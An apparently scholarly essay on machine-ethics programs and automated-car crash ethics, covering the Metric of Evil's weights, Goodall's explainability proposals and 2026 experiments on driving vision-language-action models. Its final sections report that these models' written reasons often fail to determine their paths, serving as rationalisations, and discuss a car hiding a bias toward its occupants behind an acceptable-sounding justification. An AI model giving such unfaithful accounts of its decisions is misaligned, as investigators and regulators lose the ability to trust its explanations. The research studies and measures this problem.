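Bruce McLaren's two programs rely on casuistry, or reasoning about a moral problem by comparing it with similar cases. Truth-Teller compares two cases in which somebody must decide whether to tell the truth. A person first has to code each case in symbols because the program can't read ordinary prose. Truth-Teller then lists the cases' similarities and differences, and the reasons for and against telling the truth in each. SIROCCO takes a coded problem in engineering ethics and finds relevant principles in the code of ethics of the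 US National Society of Professional Engineers.

Neither program gives a verdict, and this was deliberate. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe McLaren's view that a program has to oversimplify its inputs to deliver moral verdicts, while one that avoids oversimplifying can offer relevant information but no verdict. An engineer with a week to think may well prefer the information, but a car with two seconds cannot use it, because whatever its software does amounts to a decision, even if it does nothing. If McLaren is right, any moral program that drives a car will oversimplify, and it matters how much damage this does.

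The Metric of Evil is the US Army's program for comparing two military actions. Its developers, including Reed, defined evil as harm that somebody intended or could have foreseen. The user enters a low and a high estimate for each of 27 consequences, such as civilians killed, people made homeless and treaties broken. The user also enters a level of confidence in each range, and whether the harm was intended, foreseen or neither. The ranges and confidence levels make it the only one of the six programs with a serious treatment of uncertain numbers.

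The central formula is a weighted sum:

E = Σ wᵢ × nᵢᴰ × mᵢᶠ

Here E is the evil of an action, n is the amount of a consequence (for example, the number of people killed), w is its weight and m measures how intentional it was. The exponent D, the "Diminishment Factor", controls how much each further harm of the same kind adds. At D = 0.85, ten deaths count 10^0.85 ≈ 7.1 times as much as one. The exponent f, which Reed and Jones call F and set at 3, controls how much intention matters.

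Their explanation of the exponents doesn't fit the formula. They write that a high F makes intended and merely foreseen harm count about the same, but raising m to a higher power pulls the two further apart. They also write that when D is below 1, each further harm adds progressively more evil. It actually adds progressively less, as the exponent's name suggests, and their conclusion that the occurrence of a harm matters much more than its amount depends on this. These are probably slips in the prose, but they matter because the tool is meant to help commanders decide whom to put in danger.

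To set the weights, the developers asked 35 people to compare the actions of different sides in historical conflicts such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers or Army civilians, and fifteen were religious professionals or professors. The developers then adjusted the weights step by step until the program matched these people's judgments as often as possible. A match meant that both rated the same side as worse, even if one rated it slightly worse and the other much worse. The developers made two versions, one in which every consequence had to keep some weight and another in which weights could fall to zero.

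| | All consequences keep some weight | Weights may fall to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants killed | 30% | 90% |
| Non-combatants wounded | 8% | 0% |
| Non-combatants captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Friendly soldiers killed | 2% | 0% |
| Enemy soldiers killed | 2% | 0% |
| Enemy soldiers captured or missing | 1% | 3% |
| National promises broken | 4% | 0% |
| Exponent D | 0.85 | 0.5 |

The first version has some odd implications. If the harms are equally intentional, one broken national promise (4) counts as worse than the deaths of two friendly soldiers (2 × 2^0.85 ≈ 3.6). The second version agreed better with the judges but is even odder. It gives no weight to the deaths of a commander's own soldiers or to wounded civilians. With D at 0.5, a hundred civilian deaths count only ten times as much as one. In a car, the same exponent would make hitting four pedestrians only twice as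 bad as hitting one.

Few of the judges can have believed all this. The likelier explanation is that there were only four historical cases, and whether civilians died was enough to predict most of the answers. Reed and Jones report that the second version compared well with the experts' average judgments and did much better than chance, but they say that four cases and 35 people cannot support strong generalisations. So a program can match people's verdicts on a few cases while using values that few of them would accept, and it would go wrong when a case depended on something other than civilian deaths.

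Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, built a successor to the Metric partly for this reason. It scores how far each action violates ethical principles, drawn from sources such as Ross's duties and the US law of armed conflict, instead of counting casualties and buildings. The new model matched expert judgments better than the Metric did, and no single principle dominated the others, including the one against harming civilians. But the comparison used the scenarios on which the researchers had calibrated the new model. They also found that people, including experts, disagreed greatly about those scenarios. The Metric had matched the experts' judgments about as well as a human expert did, which is a modest achievement if experts often disagree with each other.

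### From a verdict to a path

Goodall concludes that computers can already solve ethical problems automatically, citing MedEthEx and the Metric of Evil as his main evidence, though he says much work remains, especially on calibration and uncertainty. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a program can often reproduce the verdict a chosen group of experts would give, provided that a person has first described the case in the form the program needs and that the case resembles those the program was fitted to. This is real progress on putting values into terms a computer can use. The programs did much less to help state society's values, because their builders mostly took the values of a few professionals as given.

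The developers of the Metric were more cautious than Goodall. According to Reed and Jones, they did not design it to help soldiers make decisions in real time or to direct autonomous robots, though they saw it as a step in that direction. They had a prototype but declined to call it fit for practical use. The Metric can only rank one action as less evil than another, and the less evil action may still be wrong. This limitation would matter less in a car, because in an unavoidable crash the car has to do something and needs a ranking of its options.

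A more basic obstacle is that all six programs need a person to describe the case. The 2026 motion planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* gets its picture of the road from the rest of the car's software. It can calculate risk from any road user's perspective and plan a path that the car can follow. None of the six programs could do any of this. Jeremy could add up the harm to a cyclist and a passenger, but only after somebody had typed in both figures, and it could not have found a third path that was better for both.

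However, the planner has less moral content than MedEthEx. Knowing that a path is riskier for the cyclist does not determine how much extra risk to the cyclist is acceptable for the passenger's sake. An engineer could add Hansson's limits by discarding every path that puts any one person above a fixed risk and choosing the path with the lowest total risk from the rest, but someone would have to set the limit. When every path exceeds the limit, as in the runaway truck example, the car would need a separate rule for how to crash.

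## The demand that a car explain its crash decisions

In the companion paper, Goodall sketches a rule for how an automated car should crash. He also wants the car to explain its crash decisions afterwards in ordinary language.

### Three paths on a bridge

Goodall adapted his example from a 2012 *New Yorker* blog post by Gary Marcus. An automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The software can choose among three paths:

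- A: steer left and off the bridge. This guarantees a severe crash, but one that involves no other vehicle.
- B: hit the bus head-on, which is a moderate crash for both vehicles.
- C: try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, nobody crashes, but it has drifted so far that this is unlikely. Otherwise the vehicles collide severely at their corners, which is more likely to injure people than a full frontal crash.

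To compare the paths, Goodall offers what he calls a primitive formula for expected harm:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x|X)

Here s(x) is the severity of a possible outcome x, and P(x|X) is its probability if the car takes path X. The car takes the path with the lowest total.

Goodall puts no numbers into the formula, so the ones below are invented. The severity is 70 for leaving the bridge, 40 for a head-on crash and 90 for a corner collision. The bus has a 90% chance of staying where it is. The other columns increase the severity of any collision with the bus to include harm to its passengers.

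| Path | Bus passengers ignored | Harm to them adds 20 | Harm to them adds 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| C | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 0.9 × 110 = 99 | 0.9 × 125 = 112.5 |
| The car takes | B | B | A |

The columns differ only in their severity scale, which determines whether the car hits the bus or drives off the bridge. Goodall calls severity "the most morally difficult component" of the formula, and says that estimating outcomes and probabilities is the most technically complex part.

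But the probabilities involve moral choices too, as Goodall's own evidence shows. He quotes the safety researcher Leonard Evans, who found that when two drivers collide, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. A car with facial recognition could use these facts to improve its estimates, and would then tend to steer towards young men. Goodall expects that many people would find this disturbing, and a programmer who agrees has to deliberately make the estimates less accurate.

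### From agreed rules to a neural network

Goodall proposes introducing crash ethics in three phases, as the technology becomes available. In phase 1, which he considered feasible in 2014, developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists would agree on a public set of rules. Under these rules, the car would choose an injury over a death and property damage over an injury, and would give priority to protecting vulnerable road users. If two paths lead to similar injuries, the car would use a numerical safety metric, which Goodall suggests basing on the values doctors use when deciding, for example, who receives an organ transplant. If the rules conflict or don't cover the case, the car would brake and evade.

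Even these modest rules are hard to apply to the bridge case. Suppose path A would kill the car's only occupant, while path B would injure that person and twenty bus passengers. Under the rule that injuries are better than death, the car should take B, however many people are injured, but Goodall's general aim for this phase is to minimise total damage, which could mean taking A. If the software treats this as a conflict, it has to brake and evade, but it can evade the bus only by taking A or C, and braking in the lane leads to a slower version of B.

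In phase 2, a neural network would learn to handle the cases the rules leave open, and the rules would still limit what it could do. People would score the possible actions in simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. Goodall compares this to machine translation, where programs that learned from examples did much better than rules written by experts. He also mentions ALVINN, an early project at Carnegie Mellon University whose network learned to steer from two minutes of human driving.

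Goodall wants the network trained on people's scores rather than on their driving, because a driver might push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself without believing that this is right. But people's considered judgments also differ. In a later paper, *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Goodall cites surveys in which people strongly disagreed about how much risk a car's passenger should accept to protect pedestrians. A network trained on everybody's scores would end up with a compromise that perhaps nobody holds.

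Phase 3 of Goodall's approach requires the car to explain its decisions. A trained network's knowledge is spread over many numerical connections, and nobody can trace a decision back through them as they could with a decision tree. Goodall proposes rule extraction, which derives readable rules that approximate what the network does. A program could then put the rules into ordinary language, for example "if a person is ahead and the next lane is probably clear, swerve". He concedes that some decisions won't match any extracted rule, that some rules will be too complicated, and that the method was still at the research stage. Crashes add another difficulty, because a rule that agrees with the network 99% of the time can still be wrong about the crash under investigation, and a network may well behave differently in such unusual cases.

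Goodall wants explanations partly because engineers need them for repairs. On-board data can show what a car did, but he argues that nobody can prevent a repeat without knowing why the car did it. This is a little too strong, because a manufacturer can retrain a network on the cases it got wrong and test it again without learning why it failed. But the manufacturer can't be sure which other situations would trigger the same fault.

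His other reason is that manufacturers have a motive to protect their own customers first. "Who would buy a car that might protect a stranger" at the risk of the buyer's own family, he asks. A manufacturer could hide such a preference in a neural network, and outsiders would discover it only by analysing crashes over many years. In the invented example, a car that ignores the bus's passengers takes path B, but so does a car that counts them fully and estimates that a collision would add only 20 to the total, so outsiders could not tell the two apart from a single crash. The developers of the Metric of Evil could at least see that one version of their program gave no weight to wounded civilians, because its weights were in a table.

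The chapter hardly addresses the demand that a car explain its crash decisions, apart from brief remarks on what MedEthEx and the Metric of Evil report to their users. In his summary, Goodall allows a vehicle to make ethical choices through explicit instructions, machine learning or a combination of the two, and does not require that anyone be able to understand those choices.

### Records, causes and justifications

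Two of MedEthEx's developers had made a more philosophical demand in 2007, arguing that a machine needs ethical principles it can use to justify its actions. Without them, they argued, people could not accept it as an ethical agent, even if its judgments were always correct. The machine had to do the right thing and be able to cite an acceptable principle for it, but they did not think it had to be conscious or morally responsible for its actions.

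Goodall's demand is more practical but in one respect harder to meet. An explanation helps an engineer find a fault, or a regulator find a hidden bias, only if it describes what really produced the decision. A car with a hidden bias towards its own passengers could hit the bus and then cite the principle of minimising total harm, which is acceptable but played no part in the decision.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim hold that an action has two kinds of explanation, its physical causes and the agent's reasons for it. In their account, the agent is the human programmer, and the machine may contain only rules that the programmer can ethically put there.

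After the bridge crash, an investigator might therefore ask for several different things:

- a record of what happened, such as when the bus crossed the centreline, when the car braked and how fast it was going when they collided;
- the cause of the decision, for example that the software gave path B a score of 40 because its severity scale left out the bus's passengers;
- a justification, which would be an argument that this scale is fair.

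Even a perfect record of a crash can leave its cause unknown. Most of what the public knows about the Waymo crash in Santa Monica is a record of what happened, which doesn't show why the software treated 17 mph as a suitable speed. Knowing why a car acted as it did also doesn't make the scale it used to weigh harms fair.

### Calculations that investigators can trace

In a later paper, from 2016, Goodall avoids the problem of opaque networks by recommending risk management, which extends the bridge formula to all driving. He favours it over machine learning and other "black box" methods because it is transparent and easy to adjust. After a crash or near miss, investigators could trace the decision through the software's calculations without needing rule extraction to find out how it had weighed the risks.

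His main example comes from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic signal. From the left lane it could see whether the truck is waiting at a red light or has broken down, but moving there carries some risk. The patent lists the possible bad events, each with a penalty that is its magnitude times its probability:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
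|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its current camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
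| The move interferes with a right turn | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties add up to 8, or to 58 if the car plans to turn right. The car should change lanes only if seeing the signal is worth more than that.

Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples and that Google may never have used such a system. But they show why traceable numbers are useful, because an outsider can check them. In the table, hitting a pedestrian is 2,000 times as bad as interfering with a right turn. Goodall also cites US government values from 2015, which are $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. If a missed turn delays one person by five minutes, the lost time is worth about $1.11. If one in ten collisions with pedestrians is fatal, hitting a pedestrian is about 850,000 times as bad as missing the turn, even when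 nonfatal injuries are left out, so by that standard the table gives far too much weight to convenience.

Traceable calculations can still be unfair, as Goodall shows with another Google patent. A car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It moves away from the truck and closer to the small car to reduce the total risk. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes as a result, without having been asked for their consent. Goodall also worries that if automated vehicles leave more room behind heavy vehicles, they may hit smaller and cheaper cars more often, and those cars' owners may have lower incomes.

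Goodall takes seven questions from Hansson for judging such cases, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, chose it and know about it. For the driver of the small car, the answer to all three is probably no. Publishing the calculation would change only the last answer. Goodall thinks the public might accept the lane positioning if the manufacturer were open about how the software distributes risk and could give a coherent justification for that distribution.

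The tracing also stops at the estimates that go into the risk calculation. In one of Goodall's examples, a car estimates a 70% chance that a pedestrian will run into the road, based on her recent mannerisms. In a modern car, that number would probably come from a neural network, and the risk calculation cannot show why it is 70% and not 20%. Since 2016, learned software has also taken over more of the planning. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues wrote in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) that end-to-end deep learning systems were becoming the predominant approach to planning a car's path.

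### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some of these learned systems, called vision-language-action models, now take in camera images and produce both a path for the car and text explaining its driving. At first sight, this is what Goodall wanted from phase 3. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a model that writes a short "Chain of Causation", linking something in the scene to a driving decision, and then generates a path based on the images and the text. NVIDIA trained it partly by rewarding agreement between the text and the path, which raised their consistency by 37%. A later version, Alpamayo 2 Super, became available for commercial use in August 2026. NVIDIA says it reasons in a way that developers can "inspect, validate and trust". The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* points out that regulators and courts will want to know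 why a car acted as it did.

They can learn this from the text only if the text is connected to the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in some designs the model produces the text and the path from the same visual information, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models in which the path is supposed to depend on the text. They edited each model's reasons, left the images unchanged and measured how far the path moved. In one kind of edit, they rewrote the decision, such as changing nudging left around a truck to nudging right. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and, for comparison, blanked the cameras.

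| Model | Deleting the reasons (m) | Rewriting the decision (m) | Blanking the cameras (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

(The figures are average changes over the whole path. ORION's come from a different set of scenes.)

Rewriting the decision had its largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5, but moved that model's path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the model's reasons made almost no difference. This is partly reassuring, since a safe car should follow its cameras if somebody gives it a false sentence. But it also means the text is a poor guide to what produced the path.

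Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their paths. In the 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's text described going left or right, its path ended on that side 71 times, no better than chance. The figures were 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1 and 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. The comparison may somewhat understate how well the Alpamayo models' text matches their paths, because a car that nudges left around a truck and then returns to its lane can end up slightly to either side of where it started, especially on a bend. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, so many of them were probably full turns.

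AutoVLA's results are a reason not to judge a car's explanations by whether they match its behaviour. Its text usually names the right direction, but rewriting the decision in that text moves the path by only about a quarter of a metre. Presumably the text and the path agree mostly because both follow from the same images and driving instructions.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make this point formally. They check five links, running from the scene through the written description, justification and decision to the path. If the text determines the path, all five must be consistent. But a model can pass every check and still compute its path some other way, in which case the text is a rationalisation. They also compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and find that its paths often improved even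 where its reasons stayed the same or got worse. One of the researchers, Marco Pavone of Stanford and NVIDIA, also co-wrote NVIDIA's announcement of its newest Alpamayo model, so the criticism comes partly from inside the company.

To remedy this, they trained a model with rewards for consistent reasons. Its reasoning was 4% more faithful by their measure than that of the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions. The training also made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations that they created by editing images. The gain in faithfulness is small, and the measure covers only consistency, which they argue is not enough.

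Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion in *CausalDriveBench*. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation between how well a model answered questions about causes in a traffic scene and how accurately it predicted the car's path (r = −0.1). With so few models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons and its path did not change, but they tried this in only one scene.

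None of these experiments involved an unavoidable crash, and the models' reasons are not about ethics. "Nudge right due to the stopped truck" may correctly identify why the car moved, but it omits how much risk the move put on a cyclist to the right. In ordinary driving, there may be no text. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model meant to run inside the car, which writes out its reasoning only when needed, to save computing power during routine driving. Much of the risk Goodall discusses arises in routine driving, such as when a car passes a cyclist.

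Legal requirements could fill some of this gap. Fernández Llorca and colleagues described the European Union's AI Act when it was still a proposal. The proposal required record-keeping, transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, but left the details for cars to separate vehicle-approval law. It was also unclear which parts of a car would count as safety components. In machinery law, a safety component is something the product can work without, such as an emergency stop button, but an automated vehicle can't drive without the software that keeps it safe.

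Good records would help expose the hidden bias that worries Goodall, even if the car never explained itself. If a manufacturer had to keep the sensor data and the exact version of the software, investigators could replay the bridge crash in simulation with an empty bus, then with a full one, and then with more people in the car. If the car hit the bus whether it was full or empty, but changed its path to protect its own extra passengers, investigators would have strong evidence that the software favoured the car's occupants.
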